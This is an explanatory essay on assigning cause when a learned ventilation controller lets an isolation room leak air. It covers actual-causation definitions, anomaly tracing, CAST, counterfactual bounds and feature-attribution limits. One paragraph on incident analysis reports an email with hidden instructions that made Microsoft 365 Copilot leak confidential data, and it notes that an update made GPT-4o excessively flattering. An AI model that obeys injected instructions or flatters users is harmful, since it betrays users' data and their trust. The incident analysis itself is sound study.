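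The result also depends on how investigators describe the outcome. The price did not cause the leak, but it did account for 2 of the 3 Pa by which the room's pressure exceeded the corridor's, which matters to anyone estimating how much air escaped. The conclusion about the price also depends on the estimate that each percentage point of fan speed changes the room's pressure by 0.25 Pa. If the true figure were 0.20, the room would have kept 0.2 Pa of suction had electricity been cheap. The price would then be a but-for cause of the leak, though still not of the room's suction falling below the required 2.5 Pa.

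It is hard to decide which omissions count as causes because there are so many of them. A nurse with a pressure gauge at the door could also have prevented the leak, but no sensible report would list the absence of one as a cause. Joseph Halpern's own theory of causation had a similar problem, because using equations alone sometimes led to conclusions that most people reject. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) therefore added assumptions about what normally happens. On this approach, the case for calling the missing minimum speed a cause is strong if hospitals normally set one or a standard requires it. Investigators have to learn that from standards, contracts and comparable rooms, since neither equation contains this information.

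### A backup that never acted

Suppose a contractor entered a night schedule months ago and forgot about it. Starting on the night of the failure, the schedule cuts the fan to 50 per cent at 02:15, unless the fan is already running more slowly. At 50 per cent, the room would be 2.5 Pa above the corridor. But the controller had already slowed the fan to 48 per cent, so the schedule had no effect.

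If the controller had kept the fan at 72 per cent, the schedule would have caused a leak five minutes later. Air would have leaked out that night either way, so neither the controller nor the stuck sensor is a but-for cause of the leak any longer. An investigator who relied on the but-for test would clear them both, even though the controller slowed the fan and the schedule never changed its speed.

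*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses the usual name for this pattern, *preemption*, in which two routes could each have produced the outcome, but one operated and kept the other from operating.

If the outcome is described more exactly, as the leak between 02:10 and 02:15, the controller is still a but-for cause of it. But so is anything else that changed the leak's timing or size, which means the electricity price counts as a cause again.

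The but-for result is still useful for preventing another leak. If the hospital removed the learned controller and kept the schedule, the room would leak the next night. A minimum speed of 75 per cent would have prevented the leak on either night if it applied to every command, not just the learned controller's.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Judea Pearl, also a computer scientist, published a definition of *actual cause* in 2001 that deals with preemption, and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, replaced it with a simpler version. All three versions use a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that give the value of each variable in terms of others. The schedule case needs four variables, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no:

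- C: the controller slows the fan at 02:10
- S: the schedule is in force
- A: the schedule slows the fan at 02:15
- L: air leaks out of the room that night

The equations are

A = 1 if S = 1 and C = 0, otherwise 0

L = 1 if C = 1 or A = 1, otherwise 0

Under the 2015 definition, C = 1 is an actual cause of L = 1 if it meets three conditions.

1. Both C = 1 and L = 1 happened.
2. Investigators can choose a set of other variables, hold them at the values they actually had that night, change C to 0, and find that L becomes 0. The set may be empty.
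3. No smaller part of the proposed cause meets the first two conditions. This keeps out irrelevant additions. Without it, as Halpern points out, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would be a cause of a fire.

In symbols, the second condition is

[C ← 0, W ← w*] L = 0

where W is the chosen set and w* the values its variables actually had. If the set is empty, this is the but-for test, so any single factor that passes the but-for test is also an actual cause.

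| Case | C | S | A | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Change C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Change C and hold A at its actual value | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change S | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The schedule did not slow the fan that night, so investigators may hold A at 0. Changing the controller's action, C, then prevents the leak, so that action is an actual cause. The same steps put the stuck sensor back on the list of causes. The schedule is not an actual cause, because air leaks with or without it, and holding other variables at their actual values does not change that. The price is not one either, because the fan would have run at 56 per cent even if electricity had been cheap.

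The earlier versions let investigators imagine things that had not happened, and as a result the 2001 version admitted some false causes. Suppose a technician had enabled a purge mode that would reverse the room's pressure if an operator pressed a button, but nobody pressed it. Under the 2001 definition, an investigator could imagine that the operator had pressed the button and the controller had not acted. In that scenario, the leak would depend on whether the purge mode was enabled, so enabling it would count as a cause of the actual leak even though it played no part in it. The 2005 and 2015 versions both avoid this.

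A related test suits plants, where pressures and temperatures change continuously. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) replaces the proposed cause with an action that does nothing, then checks whether another action has become the cause. If one has, the test replaces that too, and repeats until no action takes over. In the schedule case, investigators would remove the controller's command and find that the schedule now causes the leak. They would then remove the schedule's command as well and find that the fan stays at 80 per cent and suction at 5 Pa.

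Sometimes two faults occur together, and either alone would have caused the failure. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Suppose the exhaust damper had also jammed shut at 02:10, and the jam alone would have reversed the pressure. Under the 2015 definition, neither the controller nor the damper is a cause by itself, but the two together are a cause, and the hospital would have to fix both.

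### Objections to the definition

*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) defends holding some variables at their actual values as a way to examine one causal path while keeping everything off that path as it was, though it concedes that the idea seems "somewhat *ad hoc*" at first. Investigators already reason this way when they object that the schedule never actually sent a command.

More seriously, the result depends on which variables the model includes. If investigators leave out A and write only that air leaks when C = 1 or S = 1, the model treats the controller and the schedule alike, and only the two together count as a cause. To include A, the investigators need evidence that the schedule never acted, such as a command log, so a poor record can change the finding about cause as well as the timeline.

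Halpern discusses a railway example with the same weakness. An engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, but the tracks rejoin and the train arrives anyway. Flipping the switch is not a cause of the arrival if one variable records which track the train took, but it becomes a cause if the model has separate variables for "went left" and "went right". Halpern again appeals to normality to exclude this result, since it would be very strange for a train to avoid the left track with the switch set to the left.

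In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, the philosopher Beckers (2021) objects that researchers have developed the definitions by adjusting them whenever they find an example that an existing definition gets wrong. He argues that there are too many examples and conflicting intuitions for this to end in agreement. He starts instead from an idea that Pearl proposed and then dropped, that a cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect. He builds 12 definitions from this idea. One is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 version, and this equivalence justifies that version better than its record on examples does, but Beckers prefers another. In his preferred definition, the cause must help to guarantee the effect along a particular route, and the alternative must fail to guarantee it along any part of that route. This definition also makes the controller a cause in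 the schedule case, because the schedule would have acted by a different route.

Researchers still disagree about how to define a cause. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) examines seven successive definitions by one pair of researchers and argues that the pair kept changing their minds about what distinguishes the railway switch from preemption. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) proposes another definition, based on whether the outcome would depend on the cause in a simplified model that ignores the backup. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), nobody has found a universal mathematical definition, and some researchers argue that there shouldn't be just one. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is right, only that it is useful.

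An inquiry can report two facts the hospital needs without waiting for agreement: the controller caused this leak, and there would still have been a leak without the controller.

### Tracing an anomaly through plant data

The investigators can write the isolation room's model by hand. In a plant with hundreds of measurements, they might instead use software that starts from an abnormal value and searches for its origin.

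*Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019) describes such a method. It requires a *causal graph*, a loop-free diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. For each variable, the method checks whether its value is surprising given the values of its direct causes. It then uses Shapley values to divide the strangeness of the final measurement among the earlier measurements.

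A simplified version for the isolation room compares each value with what its direct causes would normally produce. Before 02:10 the fan was at 80 per cent and true suction was 5 Pa.

| Variable | Value | Value expected from its causes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | 9 Pa | 5 Pa, from the true suction just before 02:10 | 4 Pa |
| Fan speed | 48% | 48%, from the reading and the price | None |
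| True suction after 02:10 | −3 Pa | −3 Pa, from the fan speed | None |

The reversed pressure is alarming, but it is expected once the fan has slowed, and the fan speed is normal for this policy when the sensor reads 9 Pa. Only the sensor reading differs from what its causes should have produced, so the method correctly identifies the sensor. It doesn't flag the policy, because the policy responded as it always would have. Because the method looks for departures from normal behaviour, it can't find a fault that has been part of normal behaviour since installation. It also can't find the missing minimum speed, because no measurement represents it.

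The investigators might not be able to produce this table. It uses the true suction, which the hospital knows only if someone had a working gauge at the door, and the expected fan speed of 48 per cent, which comes from running the policy. Because readings never exceed 5 Pa in an ordinary month, a model fitted to one would have predicted 72 per cent, and investigators relying on it would also have blamed the controller.

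Several later methods relax some of these assumptions. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) allows for changes in the relationship between variables, such as when a slipping belt makes the fan move less air at the same speed. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) separates false measurements from real changes in how the system works, and argues that earlier methods mostly show where an anomaly began but not how. That distinction is valuable in a building, but a false measurement can have physical effects when a controller acts on it, as it did at 02:10, when a false pressure reading led to a real pressure reversal.

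Loops are another obstacle. When the sensor works, suction affects the reading, the reading can affect the fan, and the fan affects suction. Investigators can remove the loop by giving each variable a time, so that the reading at 02:10 affects suction at 02:11, which affects the reading at 02:15. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda, 2025) describes a method that allows loops and doesn't need the graph in advance. It returns a shortlist containing the true root cause and any of its direct causes on the same loop. For a stuck pressure sensor, the shortlist would contain the sensor and the room's actual pressure. Investigators could decide between them using a reading from the door gauge.

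Schkoda's result holds only if the variables are linearly related and the disturbance spreads according to the same equations as in normal operation. The isolation-room policy breaks both conditions because it does not respond to readings up to 5 Pa and responds strongly above that.

### Why feedback control hides causes

When nobody has a causal graph, *causal discovery* software can try to infer one from logged data. Most of these methods assume that if one variable affects another, the two will be correlated, but a control system is designed to remove that correlation.

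Suppose a conventional control loop holds another room at 5 Pa of suction. Opening the door lowers the suction by 2 Pa, and the loop raises the fan speed by 8 percentage points to restore it. In the log, the fan speed changes when the door opens, but the pressure barely changes. A correlation analysis would link the door to the fan and suggest that pressure affects neither, although the loop responds only to pressure.

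Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, measured this effect in a simulation. For 1,000 simulated seconds, a controller adjusted its output to hold one quantity steady against a randomly varying disturbance. The quantity was the sum of the output and the disturbance.

| Pair of variables | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's output and disturbance | No | −0.999 |
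| Controller's output and controlled quantity | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled quantity | Yes | 0.043 |

Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero in these simulations. The only strong correlation is therefore between the two variables that have no direct link. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the pattern results from the controller working correctly.

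Experiments can reveal the causal links. If an engineer overrides the loop and sets the fan by hand, the pressure will respond. Experiments on a working loop need more care. If an engineer disturbs a well-controlled room and the pressure doesn't change, that is evidence that something is compensating for the disturbance.

The cause of the isolation room failure is hard to find for another reason. A working sensor never reads above 5 Pa, so its reading has no effect on the fan. The link from the sensor to the fan that caused the failure operates only when the sensor is wrong, so even a perfect method would not find it in ten years of ordinary data.

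### Tests on buildings and industrial plants

In *GRID*, Ehsan, Xia and Ortiz (2025) tested causal discovery on building data. Their software combines a statistical method, a neural network and a language model, which each propose a causal graph. The software then tests doubtful arrows by changing something, such as the temperature, in a simulation or a real room. They score the resulting graph with F1, which combines the share of proposed arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found, and equals 1 for a perfect graph.

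The software scored between 0.65 and 1.00 across six test settings. It recovered the graph exactly in three controlled settings, scored 0.89 on a public set of real building data, and did better overall than ten other methods.

These scores are less impressive than they look. The basic graph has five variables, with arrows from temperature, humidity and air quality to energy use and occupant satisfaction. The software's rules already forbid arrows out of energy use and satisfaction, and someone who drew every arrow from the three conditions to the two outcomes would reproduce the graph exactly. The researchers also defined the correct graphs themselves from knowledge of buildings, and they acknowledge that other structures are possible. The graphs have no loops, although heating uses energy to change a room's temperature, which in turn determines how much heating the room needs.

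The test also scores arrows in a graph, whereas an investigator needs to trace a fault to its source. Ehsan and colleagues cite a figure of 8 to 12 hours for a technician to diagnose a fault by hand, with 60 per cent accuracy, but their own scores do not measure diagnosis.

*Knowledge-Graph-Guided Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Explainable Root Cause Analysis in Automotive HiL Validation* (2026) reviews a fault-detection method tested on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test that simulates a chemical plant. Compared with common alternatives, the method improved the rate of correct detections by 23.1 per cent and cut false alarms by 60.8 per cent. However, such methods need many recorded faults for training, and a hospital investigating its first failure of a learned controller has only one.

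Even experienced engineers can't always work backwards from symptoms to a single fault. *Development of FDD-ON* (2026), which organises knowledge about faults in air-handling systems, gives the example of a pressure sensor that reads too low and an outdoor-air damper stuck too far open. Both faults can cause similar changes in fan speed, fan power and cooling-valve position. The sensible response is to inspect the damper and check the sensor against another gauge. Engineers can also give the software any causal links they already know. *RADICE* (Tonon, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets experts do this when diagnosing slow computer systems. In a building, engineers could add the known link from pressure reading to fan command instead of trying to infer it from the data.

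### Analysing the organisation as well as the plant

None of these methods explains why the hospital let the controller run a protective fan when nobody had tested it on false readings. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, the engineer Leveson (2026) argues that many accidents happen because parts that each work as designed interact dangerously. She therefore treats safety as a matter of control. People, software and organisations all have to keep a system within safe bounds, and investigators ask why they didn't.

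Her method for investigating accidents is CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory). Investigators draw the control structure from the plant up to management and regulators. For each part, they record its safety responsibilities, the controls and feedback available to it, and its *process model*, the picture of the plant it bases its decisions on. They then ask why each unsafe decision seemed reasonable at the time.

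Leveson applies this to the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with liquid ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. An automatic protection system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, so the pressure kept rising until the reactor exploded. The protection devices worked as designed. Operators had added heat because they thought the reactor was starting too slowly, and their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. That had been true of the original catalyst, but its composition had changed since it was tested, and nobody had repeated the test.

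The plant had no learned controller, but retraining such a controller can also change a component after people have tested it.

A CAST analysis of the isolation room might look like this, if interviews produced the answers in the last column.

| Part of the control structure | Responsibility | Unsafe decision or omission | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Set a fan speed that keeps the room safe | Slowed the fan to 48 per cent | A reading of 9 Pa |
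| Vendor's developers | Train and test the policy | Tested only with working sensors | The building's own limits to stop a bad command |
| Controls contractor | Configure limits and alarms | Set no minimum fan speed | The vendor's software to reject impossible readings |
| Hospital's engineering managers | Approve control of the room | Approved the policy after ordinary tests | Both companies to have checked for sensor faults |

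The vendor and the contractor each expected the other to provide the protection, and the hospital expected both to provide it. A but-for test can confirm that a minimum speed would have prevented the leak, but it can't reveal this misunderstanding. Replacing the sensor would leave the misunderstanding in place for the next room. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warns against "root cause seduction", in which believing in a single root cause gives people an illusion of control and they fix one symptom after another.

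CAST's breadth is also a weakness, because almost any organisation has unclear responsibilities and hurried approvals, even if its rooms never leak. The method has no calculation to show which of them mattered. It also depends on access to people, so Leveson, who worked from the published report on Moerdijk, says she could only guess at some of the reasons for management's decisions. The most rigorous comparison in her paper covers a related method for predicting hazards, not CAST. At a fertiliser plant, a team using the traditional method produced 436 recommendations and still missed a requirement that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. This is evidence of a gap in the traditional method, but it doesn't show that CAST identifies the right causes after an accident.

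### System, contextual and cognitive factors

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a similar analysis for software agents built on language models. In it, *system factors* and *contextual factors* lead to *cognitive errors*, which lead to the incident. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, learning method, standing instructions and surrounding code. Contextual factors are features of the situation, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or false information. Cognitive errors are the agent's visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting.

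In the isolation room, training without sensor faults is a system factor and the stuck sensor is a contextual one. Slowing the fan on an impossible reading is the cognitive error, but it is hard to tell whether it was an observation error, in which the policy overlooked something, or an understanding error, in which it misjudged what the reading implied. The policy turns 9 Pa into a fan speed in one calculation, so there is no intermediate step to inspect. Ezell and colleagues don't assume that agents think like people, and use these labels only to generate hypotheses. The labels are more useful for an agent that writes out its reasoning, although that text may not reflect how the agent actually reached its decision.

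The missing minimum speed is also hard to classify. It's a system factor if the limit belonged in the vendor's software and a contextual factor if it belonged in the building's software. Ezell and colleagues accept such overlaps and recommend choosing the category that best helps to find a remedy. The choice also suggests to the hospital which company should pay for the remedy.

Without records, the categories can suggest possible causes but may not show which one occurred. In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether the assistant had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. They list the logs and reasoning records that would help settle the question.

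Another example is an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that the cause was a combination of several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. The framework can categorize each change, but establishing which ones mattered would take a series of retraining experiments.

### How the choice of analysis affects blame

Each analysis points to different people. Tracing the anomaly leads to the stuck sensor, and so to whoever maintains it. Testing the policy's response leads to the vendor. CAST adds the contractor and the hospital's managers. A company that can choose the method therefore has some control over who looks responsible, even if it reports every result honestly.

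The choice of suspects can be hard to notice inside a causal model. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, only variables can be causes, not the equations that connect them. If a vendor wrote the policy into the model as an equation and the sensor reading as a variable, investigators could find that the sensor reading caused the leak, but never that the policy did. To test the policy, they have to add a variable for whether it responds to readings above 5 Pa. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* requires an explicit list of suspects, along with a list of the variables that investigators may hold fixed.

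Ranking causes requires another judgement. In the Tempe crash, the safety board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. A but-for test gives no basis for that order, because either an attentive operator or Volvo's own braking system, which Uber had switched off, might have prevented the death.

In an earlier paper, Leveson argued that the best accident models go beyond blame and help engineers learn as much as possible about everything involved. That is good advice for preventing accidents, and staff will probably speak more freely to investigators who follow it. But lawyers and insurers will read the report whatever its purpose, and an account that attributes the failure to four organisations may benefit the one that contributed most to it.

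The formal methods have the advantage that anyone can check them. Their results follow from the investigators' choice of outcome, possible causes and equations, so a critic has to object to a particular choice. CAST is better at finding possible causes that nobody had thought to list. The hospital can therefore use interviews and the control structure to list possible causes, then test those with a measurable effect by replaying the policy and calculating the room's pressure. The report should include those that can't be tested this way, such as a hurried approval, as possible contributors, with the evidence for each.

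All the parties should see the list before the tests begin and be able to add to it. If the vendor thinks the investigators are ignoring poor maintenance, it can ask to add the date of the sensor's last calibration to the list, alongside the policy's response to 9 Pa.

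## What the evidence cannot determine

The hospital's investigators may test every cause on their list and still have unanswered questions. They can't answer some because nobody kept a record or because the vendor won't let anyone run the policy. Others would remain unanswered even with the policy file, its training history and a complete decision record.

### Policies that fit the same logs

Suppose the isolation-room controller also receives e, which is 1 when few people are in the building and 0 otherwise. On every logged night, electricity was expensive exactly when few people were in the building. Investigators who have the logs but not the policy would find that two rules fit:

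price rule: u = 80 − 6 × max(0, m − 5) − 8 × h

occupancy rule: u = 80 − 6 × max(0, m − 5) − 8 × e

| Situation | Price rule | Occupancy rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor working, electricity cheap, many people | 80% | 80% |
| Sensor working, electricity dear, few people | 72% | 72% |
| Sensor stuck at 9 Pa, electricity dear, few people | 48% | 48% |
| Sensor stuck at 9 Pa, electricity cheap, few people | 56% | 48% |

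The rules differ only in the last row, which never occurred. A rule that weights the two inputs equally also fits the logs and returns 52 per cent for that row. Ten more years of logs from similar nights would not distinguish between these rules.

The difference between the price rule and the occupancy rule could matter as soon as the electricity company moves its cheap hours to the night. If the sensor is stuck at 7.5 Pa when electricity is cheap and few people are in the building, the price rule runs the fan at 65 per cent and keeps 1.25 Pa of suction. The occupancy rule runs it at 57 per cent, and air leaks out.

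Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider the central difficulty of a black-box investigation to be separating causes that look alike from outside. An examiner who can run this policy needs only one query to separate them, using the inputs in the last row. The hospital may be able to run the test without the vendor if its own system supplies the price signal. Staff can move the patient, wait until few people are in the building, and tell the controller that electricity is cheap. If the sensor is working, the fan will run at 80 per cent under the price rule and 72 per cent under the occupancy rule.

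Training can produce the same ambiguity. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive by copying a person. If the camera image includes the dashboard, the network may learn to brake when the brake light is on, which fits the recordings almost perfectly but fails on the road. The paper also reports earlier tests in a realistic driving game, where a network that received the car's recent positions predicted recorded driving better than one that didn't, but averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the other network.

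One proposed remedy is to train policies that rely on different sets of inputs, find the situations where the policies disagree most, and ask the expert what to do there. Investigators can choose their queries to a controller the same way.

Policies that behave identically may still work differently internally. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained networks to imitate one expert policy, each from a different random starting point. They then used software that calculates every state a policy can reach, and how likely each is, to find networks that behaved exactly alike. Some of these networks relied most on different inputs. When the environment changed, a combination of such networks could be more reliable than any one of them, so the internal differences had practical effects.

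*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are closely correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, one training run may produce the price rule and the next the occupancy rule. A faithful ranking puts price first for one and occupancy first for the other, so it isn't stable. A single ranking for both is unfaithful to one of them, and a ranking that declares a tie is incomplete. This is another reason to test the installed policy rather than a retrained copy.

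### What a random policy would have done anyway

Now suppose a policy chooses at random between leaving the fan at 80 per cent and cutting it to 48. It cuts the fan with probability 0.4 when the sensor is stuck and 0.1 when the sensor works. The investigators have the policy and know both probabilities exactly. On the night in question, the sensor was stuck and the policy cut the fan. The investigators want to know whether the policy would also have cut the fan with a working sensor, which is the but-for test applied to a random choice.

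Each decision depends on a random draw of one of four types. Let p be the unknown probability of a draw that leads to a cut in either case. The other three probabilities follow from p and the totals of 0.4 and 0.1, provided the draw doesn't depend on the sensor's state.

| Type of draw | With the sensor stuck | With the sensor working | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts either way | Cut | Cut | p |
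| Cuts only if stuck | Cut | No cut | 0.4 − p |
| Cuts only if working | No cut | Cut | 0.1 − p |
| Never cuts | No cut | No cut | 0.5 + p |

No probability can be negative, so p lies between 0 and 0.1. The policy did cut the fan with the sensor stuck, which leaves the first two rows, with a total probability of 0.4. The chance that it would have cut the fan anyway is therefore

p / 0.4, which lies between 0 and 0.25

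Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that dates from 2000, derive the general result. They define the *probability of necessity* as the chance that the outcome would not have happened without the suspected cause, given that both did happen. If the outcome has probability P₁ with the cause and P₀ without it, and nothing else influences both cause and outcome, then

max(0, P₁ − P₀) / P₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(P₁, 1 − P₀) / P₁

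For the fan, this gives a range of 0.75 to 1. Tian and Pearl prove that narrowing the range requires further assumptions or further data, such as records of people's own choices to compare with experiments. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, extend such proofs to any number of actions and outcomes. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the range by using whatever investigators know about the causal structure.

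A range can be enough for a decision. Courts often ask whether a cause was more probable than not, and the stuck sensor meets that test anywhere between 0.75 and 1. If a working sensor led to a cut with probability 0.3, the range would start at 0.25, and the stuck sensor might not meet the test.

The range exists because different programs can produce the same two probabilities. In the table below, r is a random number between 0 and 1.

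| How the program uses random numbers | Cuts with the sensor stuck | Cuts with the sensor working | Chance it would have cut anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low numbers always favour a cut | r below 0.4 | r below 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Opposite ends of the range | r below 0.4 | r of 0.9 or more | 0 |
| A separate number for each case | r₁ below 0.4 | r₂ below 0.1 | 0.1 |

Someone who sees only the commands could run all three programs a million times and find no difference between them.

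### Assumptions that produce a single answer

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, replace the range with one number by adding an assumption they call counterfactual stability. Under this assumption, a change of circumstances can replace the observed outcome with another only if it multiplies the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's.

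On a night when the sensor was stuck and the policy did not cut the fan, a working sensor would have raised the probability of no cut from 0.6 to 0.9 and lowered the probability of a cut from 0.4 to 0.1. Under counterfactual stability, the policy would therefore still not have cut the fan. This rules out draws that cut the fan only if the sensor works, so 0.1 − p is zero, which makes p 0.1 and the answer 0.25.

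Their model also handles more than two outcomes. It adds a random number to the logarithm of each outcome's probability and picks the outcome with the largest total. To work out what would have happened in other circumstances, it changes the probabilities but keeps the random numbers. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that no data can distinguish this mechanism from others with the same probabilities. The second program in the table, for instance, violates their assumption.

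Reasonable assumptions can also lead to different answers. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives a small example in which an outcome has an ordinary probability of 0.6. After an observation from a different starting point, Oberst and Sontag's model raises the probability to 0.65. Lally and colleagues find this odd because the outcome was also possible from that starting point but did not happen. Their additional assumption returns the probability to 0.6. Without either assumption, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

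Ranges also widen over a series of decisions. If the policy cut the fan three times that night, with an independent random draw each time, the chance that at least one cut would have happened anyway is between 0 and 1 − 0.75³, or 0.58. Ranges widen further when the probabilities are estimates. If the probability estimated at 0.4 could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.45, and the one estimated at 0.1 anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15, the upper limit for a single cut rises from 0.25 to 0.15 / 0.35, or 0.43.

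*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) calculates limits that allow for both kinds of uncertainty, then searches for the fewest changed actions that would have achieved a better outcome under every model not yet ruled out. This search is more useful to the hospital because investigators who disagree about the mechanism could still agree that a different command at 02:10 would have been enough to improve the outcome.

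### When a seed and the code settle the matter

If the vendor logged the random seed and kept the exact code, the investigators don't need any of these assumptions. They can regenerate r, change the reading to that of a working sensor, and run the code again. Under the first program, an r of 0.07 would have produced a cut anyway, while an r of 0.3 would not. The seed is useless without the code. If they have only the code, they can still identify the program and replace the range with a single value (0.25, 0 or 0.1).

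The method works only if all the randomness came from the seed. Some software takes random numbers from electrical noise or the timing of messages, and investigators can't recover those numbers unless they were stored. The investigators should also run the program from the start of the period they want to change. If the program draws an extra random number whenever a reading looks unusual, correcting one reading shifts every later draw.

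No log can contain a random seed that would reproduce physical events in the building. Software does not generate events such as a nurse opening the door at 02:12 or a gust of wind changing the corridor's pressure, so the investigators have only ranges or assumptions for whether they would have happened.

They also depend on a correct model of the world. Oberst and Sontag tested their method on 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A tenth of the patients died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under a newly learned treatment policy. In the simulator, that policy was worse than the original. The model left out blood glucose, so it predicted recovery for patients whose glucose was dangerously low. Reviewing individual cases exposed the error, and Oberst and Sontag recommend the method for this purpose.

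### The impossibility theorem for feature attribution

Attribution scores also have a limit that more computing power does not remove. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers someone who sees only the scores for one decision and wants to know how the model would respond if one input changed. The paper's theorem has three main premises.

- The method is *complete*, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline.
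- The method is *linear*. If the model just adds separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.
- The model could be any of a rich set of functions, as neural networks can, and the baseline includes values some distance from the input under study.

Under these premises, take any two behaviours near the input, such as "a higher reading slows the fan" and "a higher reading speeds it up". Any test that uses only the scores satisfies

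specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the test's worst-case chance of accepting the first behaviour when it is true, and sensitivity is its worst-case chance of rejecting the first behaviour when the second is true. No such test can guarantee better results than a coin toss, which achieves 0.5 for both.

The proof constructs a model with any desired behaviour near the input and any desired score by adjusting its outputs elsewhere. A version for the isolation room needs only a second policy that agrees with the real one at 5 and 9 Pa but responds in the opposite direction near 9 Pa. Its remaining outputs are filled in to join these parts of the policy.

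| Reading, with electricity dear | Real policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Pa | 72% | 72% |
| 8.5 Pa | 51% | 45% |
| 9 Pa | 48% | 48% |
| 9.5 Pa | 45% | 51% |

If both policies also subtract the same 8 points for expensive electricity, both have Shapley values of −24 for the sensor and −8 for the price at 02:10. Someone with only those scores can't tell whether a slightly higher reading would have made the leak worse or better.

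Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case result might not apply to the networks people train in practice. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tried to infer from the scores whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Simpler methods such as gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method performed close to chance on images. Building data is more like the tabular data than the images, but none of the datasets came from a controller.

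The theorem still allows reliable conclusions in some cases. If the model is linear, all the usual methods recover its behaviour exactly. Gradients are reliable for small enough changes. Someone who knows more about the model, or about how training shaped it, may be able to rule out the cases where the methods fail.

The theorem does not apply to investigators who can run the model repeatedly. Suppose they know that the fan speed never changes by more than 6 points per pascal. If five runs at 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 Pa all return 72 per cent, the speed cannot differ from 72 by more than 3 points anywhere between 5 and 9 Pa. The 6-point limit would not hold if a vendor's patch made the speed jump. The number of runs needed also rises steeply with the number of inputs. For one example with ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a small effect more than 90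 per cent of the time, with no false alarms.

### Whether a true account must be readable

The full list of a network's multiplications and additions is always a true account of why it chose 48 per cent. This does not establish that there must also be a short account in an engineer's terms, such as pressure, price and faulty sensor.

One reason for optimism about explaining learned controllers is that many networks consist of units like max(0, m − 5), which makes them *piecewise linear*: their inputs divide into regions, and within each region the output is exactly a weighted sum of the inputs. For the isolation room above 5 Pa, that sum is the local surrogate from earlier, 110 − 6m − 8h, which an engineer can read. Training also pushes a controller towards using quantities that matter in the building, because a policy that ignores pressure will do badly in a pressure-controlled room. The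 Sokoban network gives some support to this view, since researchers guessed which concepts it used and then changed its route by editing them.

Pessimists can reply that there may be too many regions for anyone to read. A single layer of 64 such units can divide the space of two inputs into at most 2,081 regions, but it can divide the space of 50 inputs into about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A sum with 50 terms is also hard to interpret, even when every term has a familiar name. The network's internal quantities may not match an engineer's concepts either, as with the unit that fitted both "spare suction" and "sensor fault".

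Almost all rules that turn 15 on-off inputs into one on-off command have no one-page description in any language, including one that engineers might invent for the purpose. There are about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ such rules, but a page of 3,000 characters, chosen from 100 symbols, can hold only 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ different texts.

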